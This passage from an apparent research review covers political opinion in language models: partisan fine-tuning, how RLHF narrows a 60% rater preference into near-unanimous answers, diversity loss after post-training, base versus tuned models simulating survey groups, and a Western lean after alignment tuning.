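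Prompting worked better than fine-tuning when the three models had to decide which of 1,000 bills to co-sponsor. With a prompt alone, their scores were 0.2 to 0.9 standard deviations from the average for real progressive-left members of Congress, compared with 1.1 to 1.7 after fine-tuning. Paschalides and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is better overall, which holds for the questionnaires but not for this simulated co-sponsorship.

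Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, fine-tuned several models towards the left or the right with data from partisan platforms. Each example paired a question with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and the model learned to move towards one and away from the other (Brown University, *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned*, 2024). In later experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, preference training changed stance most when the two answers disagreed, which helps explain why this method works.

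*Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024) trains a model on about 100,000 comments that Swiss parliamentary candidates wrote to explain their answers to some 200 policy questions. The training attaches metadata to the comments so that the model's answer depends on whose view the user requests, and the model doesn't take on a single new lean.

### Neutral text also moves the scores

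A change in a model's political score after partisan fine-tuning does not prove that the partisan content caused it. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks, such as summarising and answering questions. Four models, four tasks and the test's two scales gave 32 comparisons for each kind of text. By their published percentages, the political text changed the score significantly in 24 comparisons and the neutral text in 26.

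This does not contradict the partisan experiments, because the political datasets did not all promote one side. It does show that comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is not enough. Comparing models trained on opposite answers to the same questions, as Chen and colleagues and Graham and colleagues did, gives better evidence. Rozado's RightWingGPT had no such counterpart in 2023.

### What easy movement can prove

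These experiments show that pretraining does not permanently fix a model's opinions. They also make it more plausible that post-training could create a political lean by accident, since 50 answers on workplace policy were enough to shift GPT-4.1. But they do not show that fine-tuning moved ordinary assistants to the left, because it can move a model to the right just as well, and ordinary assistants seldom lean right.

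The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 after both models had gone through post-training, so the partisan examples overrode the combined result of pretraining and post-training. Being easy to override does not show that a stage played no part in producing the original opinions, because the same argument would rule out both stages. Feng and colleagues also shifted their models' opinions through further pretraining on partisan text, so fine-tuning is not the only kind of training that can change them.

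A model may also retain opinions that later training has overridden. When Liu and colleagues partly undid a second round of training that had reversed a model's politics, many of the earlier answers came back. Rozado drew no firm conclusion about what causes the usual lean. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*, he later found that base models seemed neutral but often gave incoherent answers, so a lean from pretraining might become visible only after fine-tuning.

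Measuring how much data it takes to move a model in each direction could be more informative than showing that it moves. Researchers could fine-tune a base model and its released assistant on equal and opposite sets of answers, in steps from 50 to 1,000 examples, and record how many it takes to reach the same distance left and right of centre. If both models needed more right-leaning than left-leaning examples, the resistance to moving right would already have been present after pretraining. If only the assistant did, post-training would be the likelier source. The base model would first need some neutral examples to make it answer, and Kamal and colleagues' results suggest that even those could shift its score.

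## Why tuned models give a narrower range of opinions

Training can leave a model on the same side of an issue but make it take that side far more often. Suppose a base model supports a carbon tax in 60 of 100 answers and opposes it in 40, while the tuned model supports it in 98. The minority view has almost disappeared. If this happened on many questions, half with a left-wing majority answer and half with a right-wing one, the model's average lean could stay at zero while its answer to each question became almost entirely predictable. Text-davinci-003 is an extreme case because it nearly always chose the same option when asked a given poll question.

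According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a 2023 paper by Robert Kirk and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF made outputs more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. The 2024 survey *RLHF Deciphered* lists low-entropy output as a characteristic of models trained with RLHF.

### How a 60% preference becomes 98%

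RLHF trains the model to maximise:

average reward − β × average of log(new probability / old probability)

The second term is the penalty for leaving the starting model. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. For that to hold, reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every answer to a prompt. Solving for the new probability gives:

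new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when two answers are compared, leaving the odds formula used earlier for inherited values.

The rewards come from raters' choices. Developers usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is 1 / (1 + exp(−reward gap)). If raters prefer A 60% of the time, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out giving A and B equally often, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58, the same factor as in the earlier DPO calculation. The model then gives A about 98% of the time.

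The table shows where A ends up for other values of β and other starting points, with the same 60% preference among raters.

| β | A starts at 50% | A starts at 80% | A starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.6% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 90% | 36% |
| 1 | 60% | 86% | 27% |
| 2 | 55% | 83% | 23% |

β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A small β exaggerates the raters' majority, and a large one preserves the starting model's preferences. If 60% of raters prefer one of two answers, the tuned model gives that answer 60% of the time when β is 1 and the starting model is evenly split. Other combinations can also produce 60% by coincidence (if the starting model gives the answer 20% of the time, β must be about 0.23), but no single β reproduces the raters' split on every question.

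*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. The paper stresses the influence of the starting model. Suppose that model favours answer A over answer B by 99 to 1, while raters prefer B 60% of the time. If β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 1, the trained model still chooses A 98.5% of the time. A better reward model would not help, because the calculation already assumes a perfect one.

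In their tests on Llama 2 7B, the starting model often gave nearly all the probability to one of two sampled answers, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect this is partly due to length, since every extra token lowers a text's probability. But this result is about particular wordings, and the probability of an opinion is the sum over all the ways of expressing it, which may be much less lopsided.

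### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the model can learn any set of probabilities and, like the DPO formula, that training runs until it converges. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the distortion, but point out that training still moves the model toward a distorted target.

The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β. The 98% in the example depends on using the fitted reward gap unchanged.

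The most important assumption for opinions is that the reward gap between two answers reflects a difference in the opinions they express. Bhatia and colleagues found that in most ordinary preference pairs, the answers differ in style or length instead. The reward also doesn't record who disagreed. If six of ten raters always prefer A and four always prefer B, the gap is the same as if all ten preferred A 60% of the time, although only the first group contains a lasting minority.

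### Three different measurements

"Less diverse" can mean that one model's answers vary less, that different models are more alike, or that a model reproduces the spread of opinion in a population less accurately. Models can be diverse in one of these senses but not another. Suppose the public splits 60–40 between A and B on a question. If six out of ten models always answer A and the other four always answer B, no single model's answers vary, but together they match the public exactly. If all ten choose A half the time, each model's answers vary, but the models don't differ from one another. A model that answers B 60% of the time has the same amount of spread as the public, but favors the minority answer.

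### Variety within one model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed three lines of training from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. "Think" was trained on worked reasoning written by two other models. "Instruct" started from Think's SFT version and was then trained on answers from a wider set of sources. "RL-Zero" used only reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. Each version wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. Another model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The diversity score is the average distance between these embeddings.

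| Training line | Change by the end of SFT | Change during DPO | Change during reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity. Think lost most of its variety before any preference training, so the penalty formula cannot be the whole explanation. The answers in its SFT data came from two closely related models and probably covered a narrow range. Instruct still had some variety after SFT, and DPO removed some of it, a change in the direction the formula predicts.

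The loss was especially steep on value-laden prompts, with Think losing 78% of the base model's diversity on prompts from PRISM. But the score measures similarity of meaning in general, so it can't be used to tell which viewpoints went missing. A second test checked whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. On PRISM prompts, Think's answers still contradicted one another on balance, while Instruct's did not. The researchers could not tell whether Think was expressing several viewpoints or was inconsistent.

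A model can also score low on diversity even when each of its answers covers a wide range of views. The Llama 2 chat model that Lake and colleagues tested mostly gave both sides of a question. Sixteen near-identical answers of that kind would count as low diversity, although each would include more views than a single answer from the base model.

### Similarity between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different models also converge on the same answers. It collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word,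 for a social media page about success and wealth.

The size of the effect is in dispute. Jiang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 as the similarity of randomly paired answers, but those pairs answer different requests, so they would differ anyway. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same request. Neither study collected human answers, so neither shows how alike people's responses are.

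The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers appeared to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers used a river, 13.6% used a weaver, and the rest used many rarer images. Some of the rarer images came from answers that listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85.1% used a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 12 subjects, and time was one of the least varied.

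These requests were mostly creative or practical, so the results provide little direct evidence about political opinions. They also do not show that tuning made the finished assistants similar. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data and text generated by other models as possible causes, and both can enter during pretraining or later.

### Matching how people divide

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, come closest to measuring the loss that matters for opinion surveys. They combined 20 datasets of human answers, including OpinionQA, moral dilemmas and economic choices, and asked 45 models to predict how a described population would answer. The score is, in its basic form:

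score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / an even split's distance from people)

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. A perfect prediction scores 100, and an even split across the options scores 0. (In practice, the denominator is an average over the dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people are evenly split.)

Putting nearly all the probability on one answer helps a model's score when people largely agree on that answer, but lowers it sharply when they are divided. Suppose a model gives one of four options a 99% probability and another 1%. If 90% of people chose the model's top option and 5%, 3% and 2% chose the others, the model scores 86. If people instead split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the same prediction scores −195.

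The results followed this pattern across 13 pairs of base and tuned models. Tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on the questions with the most agreement. The gain shrank steadily as people became more divided, and tuning made predictions worse above a normalised entropy of about 0.8. On this scale, 0 means that everyone agrees and 1 is an even split. For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, so tuning makes predictions worse on many contested political questions.

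Tuning still raised the score on average. Hu and colleagues estimate that the reduction in entropy lowered the score by 1.74 points, while tuning's other effects, probably including better instruction-following, raised it by 6.46 points.

Two features of the test make it hard to interpret the harm tuning does to predictions on questions that divide people. First, the researchers read base models' predictions from the probabilities of the option letters, but asked tuned models to write out percentages. Written percentages worked better for tuned models, but they are estimates of other people's answers and may differ from how the model itself would answer if asked repeatedly. Second, the near-random answering that made base models look better on OpinionQA would also help them here when people are evenly divided. This may explain some of their advantage, since the best base model scored only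 15.9 overall.

The narrowing can also be tested in ordinary conversation, without relying on answer letters. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven pairs of base and tuned models predicted what a person would write next in a dialogue. The tuned models gave much higher probability to their own output than to what people had actually written, while the base models gave about the same probability to both, as expected of a model that reproduces the range of human writing. This supports a real loss of range in the tuned models, though it concerns how people write rather than their political views.

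### When narrow answers are better

When a question has one right answer, variety in a model's answers is often error. If a base model gives three different answers for the capital of Australia and a tuned model always answers Canberra, the narrower range doesn't hurt the user. Xiao and colleagues therefore want models to match the spread of preferences only on questions without a single correct answer.

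The Olmo 3 study measured how much of the narrowing remained after discarding wrong answers. The share ranged from less than 10% on one set of programming problems to 57–64% on mathematics and 83% on instructions with a checkable format. Removing errors therefore explains nearly all of the narrowing on some tasks and little of it on others. According to the Olmo 3 study, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference-tuned models retain more diversity among high-quality outputs.

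This defence has limits even for facts. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every Olmo model less accurate than taking its single most likely answer, because the models' answers had converged on the misconception. The defence is harder to apply to opinions, because discarding the "wrong" answers on abortion and measuring what is left would require first deciding which opinions count as errors.

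### Can training restore the spread?

Newer methods recover some of the lost range of opinions, usually with a drawback. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty for moving away from the starting model with a bonus for entropy, which rewards varied answers. In theory, the probability of each answer is then proportional to exp(reward), so if 60% of raters prefer one of two answers, it gets 60% of the two answers' combined share, whatever the starting model favored. With only the entropy bonus, a small model, OPT-1.3B, wrote unnatural text because nothing kept it close to ordinary language. They therefore restored the usual penalty, but only for answers that were very unlikely under the starting model.

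This method brought Llama 2 7B's preferences between pairs of answers closer to the reward model's, cutting the gap from 2.23 to 1.57 on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. But the entropy of its output fell from 1.05 with standard RLHF to 0.79, so a method can match raters' preferences better without producing more varied text.

Changing the training data had mixed results for Olmo 3. Instruct's broader training sources gave it more variety than Think after supervised fine-tuning, but not by the end of training. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety, but its versions answered only 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Other proposals, including *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), make diversity part of the training goal.

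Training on people's actual choices preserves disagreement more directly. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on laboratory experiments, kept the base model's ability to predict answers to SimBench questions where people disagree. It scored 8.5 overall, which was higher than the base model but only about half the score of the standard tuned version, which did much better on questions where people agree.

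Some of the lost range may be recoverable without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of answers. The Olmo researchers argue that changes made when the model is used are not enough, but they tested only one, switching off Think's written reasoning, which did not restore the variety. Kang and colleagues instead have a base model write several candidate replies and a tuned model choose one without editing it. In their dialogue tests, this gave the best overall accuracy and diversity. With opinions, the range would narrow again if the tuned model always chose the same side.

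## Answering as a member of a group: base and tuned models compared

Researchers also use language models to stand in for particular groups of people, for instance to try out a questionnaire before paying for a real survey. The usual method, persona prompting, is to describe a person in the prompt, such as a Republican or someone over 65, and ask the model to answer as that person would. The model may get the group's typical answer wrong, or it may give the right typical answer far too often. Tuned models tend to do better in studies that measure the first error, and base models in studies that measure the second.

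### Three ways to give a model a persona

Santurkar and colleagues tried three kinds of persona prompt on OpinionQA. The first includes an earlier survey question, such as one about party membership, with the answer filled in. The second gives a short biographical answer in free text. The third tells the model to pretend to be, say, a Democrat. The first two suit a base model because they only supply text for it to continue, whereas the third relies on the model following an instruction.

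The test covered 500 questions on which groups often disagree and 22 groups, defined by region, education, sex, ideology, income, party, race and religion. It included no age groups, although people over 65 were among those the models matched worst by default. The score was:

steerability = average over questions of the best match score among the three prompts

With persona prompts, every model except ada moved slightly closer to the groups' opinions. The gains were similar for most groups, so a model that had matched one group better than another usually still did. With these prompts, davinci scored 0.840 with Democrats and 0.832 with Republicans, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.767 and 0.748, respectively. In AI21's models, tuning widened the gap between the parties from 0.014 to 0.034.

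Even these modest gains are probably overstated. The score uses whichever prompt came closest to the human answers on each question, and a researcher without those answers couldn't pick that prompt. The best of three prompts will also tend to beat a single default prompt even if the persona has no effect. Davinci's higher scores may again be partly due to its near-even answers.

### Playing a member of the group or describing the group

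Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues argue in *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) that earlier studies disagree because they set models two different tasks. In emulation, the model answers as one person many times, and the researcher counts the answers. In estimation, the model states what percentage of the group would choose each option. Suppose 60% of a group supports a wealth tax. A model that always plays the group's typical member will say yes every time, so emulation gives 100% support. The same model may still answer "60%" when asked to estimate the share.

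In one study, three pairs of base and tuned models answered 59 four-option questions from a 2019 Pew survey about economic inequality. The models answered for the US public as a whole and for Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes.

For emulation, each model wrote 100 free-form answers per question without seeing the options, and another language model matched each answer to an option. The base models continued an interview in which the participant had already said, for instance, that they were a Democrat. The tuned models were told to answer as someone with that attribute. For estimation, both kinds of model saw the options and filled in a list of percentages.

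The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers. Lower is better, and the largest possible distance is 3.

| Model pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

An even split across the options would score 0.582. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version and did only the estimation task, scored 0.267.

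The base models were better at emulation for every pair and every group. Two of the three tuned models did worse than an even split. Their answers were also repetitive. The overlap in word pairs between two answers to the same question was 8 to 14 times as high as for the base models, despite a high sampling temperature, which makes less likely words more common.

Tuning improved estimation in the two larger pairs. The two 7B models performed about equally on average, although the tuned one estimated the views of the whole public much better (a distance of 0.351 against 0.529). For very liberal people, however, its distance was 0.866, worse than an even split. A small tuned model may therefore estimate a country's views reasonably well but those of groups within it poorly.

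A researcher who needs only the percentages would do better with the tuned 32B model's estimates (0.347), which were closer to the survey than its base version's counted answers (0.443). With the 7B pair, the base model's counted answers (0.415) were the better choice.

### Differences between groups

Base models that answer almost at random can score well on questions that divide a group, so their success at emulation needs a further check. Free answers remove the bias towards particular option letters. But on a measure that ignores the order of the options, the base models beat an even split in only 11 of 21 comparisons, compared with 20 of 21 on the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order into account. The models seem to give answers close to the right options without matching the share of people who chose each one.

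A better test is whether a model's answers vary between personas as real groups' answers do. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how far apart each pair of the six groups was, first in people's answers and then in each model's. If the persona had no effect on a model's answers, the two sets of distances would not correlate. They correlated at 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for the tuned ones.

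The base and tuned models differed more clearly in the size of the gaps between groups. The base models' groups were about 70% as far apart as the real ones, and the tuned models' groups were about twice as far apart as the real ones. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agreed with a statement, the real gap of 20 points would become 14 points in the base model and 40 in the tuned one. In the 32B pair, the correlations were almost equal (0.61 and 0.59), so tuning mostly exaggerated the differences between groups and hardly changed which groups resembled each other.

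The 70% figure is probably too high. Only about 80 of each base model's 100 answers were usable, and two samples of 80 from the same evenly divided group would differ by about 0.11 by chance, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the apparent difference between the base models' groups must be sampling noise.

All three tuned models imitated very conservative people less accurately than very liberal ones. For tuned Qwen, the distance from the group's real answers was 1.021 for very conservative people and 0.611 for very liberal people, compared with about 0.50 and 0.49 for the base version. The gap may reflect a left-wing lean, but the very liberal respondents' answers were also less evenly split, and a model that keeps repeating one answer will fit such a group better whether or not the model leans left.

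The base and tuned models also received different prompts, so some of the gap in emulation may come from the interview format. Giving the tuned models the same interview text would show how much. The survey covers only economic questions in one country, and the models were trained on text written years after it.

### What a tuned model answers and what it describes

The same gap between answers and estimates appears within individual tuned models. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions. It took one opinion distribution from the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters and another from percentages the model wrote out.

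| | People | Option letters | Written percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match score | 1 | 0.77 to 0.80 | 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Closeness of the top answer to people's top answer | 1 | 0.75 to 0.81 | 0.77 to 0.81 |
| Spread (0 = one answer, 1 = even split) | 0.77 | 0.17 to 0.51 | 0.83 to 0.87 |

The written percentages matched people better overall, mainly because their spread across the options was closer to people's. They were slightly too even, while the answers given by letter were concentrated on one or two options. The top answers from the percentages were hardly closer to people's than those from the letters.

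Percentages that are too even can also distort comparisons between groups, as the base models' near-even answers did on OpinionQA. When OLMo 3.1 32B gave percentages without a persona, Mongolia was its second-best match among the 66, apparently because Mongolian respondents spread their answers almost evenly.

With a persona, the two distributions had different top answers on 37% of questions. A researcher could therefore find that a model's percentages match a real survey well, then run a simulation in which the characters' most common answer is different on many of the questions.

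Liu, Kaneko and Chu suggest mixing the two:

mixed distribution = w × letter probabilities + (1 − w) × written percentages

Suppose the letters give 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the percentages give 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a weight w of 0.2 on the letters, the mixture is 0.42, 0.34, 0.16 and 0.08. The first option is now on top, as in the model's own answers, and most of the spread from the percentages remains. Across six models and three sets of questions, mixing raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised the distance from human opinion from 28.8% to 33.8% of the maximum. The mixture is therefore a fairer summary of how the model will answer, but is less useful than the plain percentages for predicting a survey.

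### Staying in character with less variety

Preference tuning makes models take an assigned position more reliably. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, gave models personas that combined a group with a stance, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. They asked each model to write statements that this person would agree with, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned stance or its opposite. Steerability is the share of statements that supported the assigned stance.

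Llama 2 models averaged 81.1% with only SFT, 87.8% with DPO and 90.3% with RLHF. RLHF brought larger gains for stances common among liberals and women than for those common among conservatives and men. Variety fell as these averages rose. At 70 billion parameters, the average difference in meaning between two statements for the same persona was 0.535 after SFT, 0.478 after DPO and 0.415 after RLHF. The RLHF models had different training data from the other two, so the comparison between SFT and DPO is cleaner. The study included no base models.

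These results are consistent with the base models' success at emulation because the two tests measure different things. Suppose 55% of a group supports a policy, and one model supports it in 98 of 100 answers while another supports it in 60. If a test assigns the supporting stance and counts how often each model takes it, the first model scores higher. If the test compares the answers with the group's survey results, the second scores much higher, because the first gets the majority view right but greatly understates the disagreement within the group.

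Tuned models were also 9.7% less steerable when the person they were asked to answer as held a stance unusual for their group. The gap was widest in politics, where steerability was 92.5% for typical stances and 75.9% for unusual ones. The models sometimes produced the stereotypical view even though the prompt stated the opposite one. People with such unusual stances are common, since 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side, according to Liu, Diab and Fried's analysis of Pew data.

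Tuned models also overplay their role in conversation. Kang and colleagues had models act as travellers with a private list of preferences, talking to someone who was planning their trip. Tuned models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message on average, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. In one example, the planner only asked how the traveller was doing. The person and the base model said they were fine, while the tuned model brought up outdoor seating. The difference in counts is partly because tuned models copied the wording of the list, which made their preferences easier to detect.

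### Models tuned on a group's own writing

Another way to recover a group's spread of opinions is to train the model on text by its members. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared this with persona prompting, using Phi-3 Mini, a small tuned model. The trained versions came from OpinionGPT, an earlier project that fine-tuned a separate add-on for each group on posts from Reddit forums, such as one where people ask Germans questions. With each method, the model answered 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times for each of ten groups.

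Training on group data brought the answers closer to the survey responses for all ten groups, and closer than persona prompting did for eight of them. It also made the answers more varied, whereas persona prompts reduced variety. After training, the answers were often more varied than real people's, so more variety is not always an improvement.

Neither method reproduced the correlations between people's opinions. Human groups that score high on one question tend to score high on certain others. Williams and colleagues calculated these correlations for every pair of questions and compared the pattern each method produced with the human one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, persona prompting scored 0.16 and training on group data scored 0.09, while two random halves of the human sample agreed at 0.999. The correlations are based on the averages of only ten groups, and the study used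 one small model, but the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error.

Training separate versions may make the problem worse, since training does not link the "liberal" version's answers to the "conservative" version's. When the researchers grouped the questions into 12 broad topics, agreement rose to 0.24 for persona prompting and fell to about zero for the trained versions.

### Choosing a model for a study

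The best-supported way to predict what share of a group holds an opinion is to have a large tuned model state percentages and check them against real answers to some of the questions. The tuned models in SimBench also did better with written percentages. Predictions from small models warrant more caution, particularly for subgroups.

A base model is the better starting point for simulated interviews or conversations, where the variety has to come from the answers themselves. Researchers should expect to discard some answers, about one in eight to one in five in Grief-Albert and colleagues' tests. Kang and colleagues also warn that base models can wander off topic or lose track of a person's goals in a long conversation. They reduce that problem by having a tuned model select among a base model's replies. They recommend starting from samples of a real person's dialogue, because a few demographic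 labels fit many different people.

A tuned model's narrowness does less harm when the task is to argue for one assigned position, and its reliability is useful. A study of how an assistant will behave when it plays a role should sample answers from that assistant in the format people will use, since its percentages may not match its answers. Neither persona prompts nor the group-tuned versions of Phi-3 can adequately replace human respondents in research on how opinions are related, such as whether views on family predict views on authority.

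## Whether alignment training favours American and Western opinion

When not given a persona, assistants tend to answer international surveys more like Americans and Western Europeans than like people in much of Asia, Africa and the Middle East. This resemblance does not show that alignment training caused the lean, since the base model may already have had it after learning from mostly English text. Testing whether alignment training contributed requires comparing the same model before and after tuning.

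### How closely finished models match national publics

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice survey questions and the answers people gave in many countries. The questions come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys (2,203) and the World Values Survey (353). The researchers put these questions to one Anthropic model trained with RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method for training a model to follow written principles.

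They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of this quantity:

divergence = entropy of the average of the two distributions − average of their two entropies

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. Unlike the match score, it does not depend on the order of the options.

The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they were often more liberal than Americans' answers. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. The model rated sex between unmarried adults unacceptable 0.8% of the time, while about 31% of both Americans and Russians did.

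Durmus and colleagues report in a footnote that they varied the amount of RLHF and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. This counts against RLHF as the cause, but they give no figures and do not say whether the comparison included a model without RLHF.

Newer studies still find the resemblance. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a single Western-leaning profile when the prompt names no country. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that used the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries by how secular their values are and how much they stress self-expression over survival. That work placed every model in the same quarter of the map as Scandinavia and Western Europe.

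The exact ranking of countries depends on how researchers measure the models' answers, though. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely six tuned models matched them. When the models wrote out percentages, the Netherlands came 36th on average and Mongolia 14th. When the researchers combined those percentages with the probabilities the models gave to the option letters, the Netherlands rose 15 places and Mongolia fell 11.

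### The same models before and after tuning

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested the effect of tuning directly by comparing two base models of 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, with seven tuned models built on them. They later added two pairs of base and tuned models from Chinese developers. They used the 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in the United States, Germany, Australia, Brazil, Jordan, China and Nigeria had all answered. The prompts were in English and ended just before the letter of the answer.

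The researchers measured agreement as 1 minus the divergence and subtracted the model's agreement with each country from its agreement with the United States. The Llama 2 base model agreed with Americans 0.3 percentage points more than with Jordanians, and this gap grew to 4.5 points in the chat model. The gap between Americans and Chinese grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The base model agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans, but the chat model agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians.

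| Base model | Tuned versions | Source of preference judgments | American lead over Jordan, China and Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat | People | Grew |
| Llama 2 | Tülu 2, then Tülu 2 DPO | GPT-4 | Grew |
| Mistral | OpenChat 3.5, then Starling | GPT-4 | Grew |
| Mistral | Mistral SFT, then Zephyr | GPT-4 | Grew |
| Qwen 1.5 | Qwen 1.5 Chat | Not stated | Changed little |
| Yi | Yi Chat | None (SFT only) | Grew |

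The effect appeared in most of the models but not in Qwen. The models in the first four rows are far from independent tests, because they share two base models and three of them were trained on GPT-4's judgments. Agreement with Germans, Australians and Brazilians hardly changed relative to agreement with Americans, so the shift favoured a wider group than Americans alone.

According to Ryan and colleagues, Yi's developer tuned it on a dataset that was almost entirely in Chinese, yet the model still moved away from Chinese opinion relative to American opinion. A model can side with China's government without answering surveys as Chinese people do, so the Qwen result need not conflict with the later finding that tuning made Qwen 2.5 favour China in international disputes.

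### Why a larger American lead need not mean closer agreement

One question in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. The table shows how people answered, in percent.

| Country | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not a moral issue | Depends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33 | 16 | 47 | 4 |
| Germany | 41 | 14 | 40 | 4 |
| Australia | 36 | 10 | 46 | 7 |
| Brazil | 29 | 47 | 20 | 3 |
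| China | 12 | 42 | 38 | 7 |
| Nigeria | 6 | 69 | 17 | 7 |
| Jordan | 3 | 86 | 11 | 2 |

Suppose a base model splits its answers evenly over the four options. Its agreement is 0.90 with Americans and 0.83 with Nigerians. If the tuned version says "not a moral issue" 90% of the time and gives the other three answers, in the table's order, 5%, 2% and 3% of the time, its agreement is 0.82 with Americans and 0.51 with Nigerians. The gap in favour of Americans has grown from 0.07 to about 0.3, although the tuned model agrees less with both groups.

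Text-davinci-003's liberal lean on OpinionQA was the same kind of relative shift. Base Llama 2's gaps between countries may be small only because its answers were close to even. Ryan and colleagues report how agreement differs between countries but not the level of agreement with each, so their results show a relative shift without showing whether the tuned models came closer to American opinion. Researchers could find out by reporting agreement with each country separately and repeating the comparison after flattening the tuned model's answers to the base model's entropy.

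### What the reward model preferred

Ryan and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Starling. They collected 554 questions about countries from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag, and answered each one with 181 countries in turn. After they reversed the ranking for negative questions, the United States came second, behind Morocco.

For 21 countries, the reward model's ranking closely followed Americans' favourability ratings in Gallup polls, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023. The full ranking looks less Western, with Botswana and Senegal in the top ten and Germany below Jordan. Without similar polls from other countries, the correlation also doesn't show that the preferences were specifically American, since Canadians or Japanese people might have ranked the 21 countries in much the same order.

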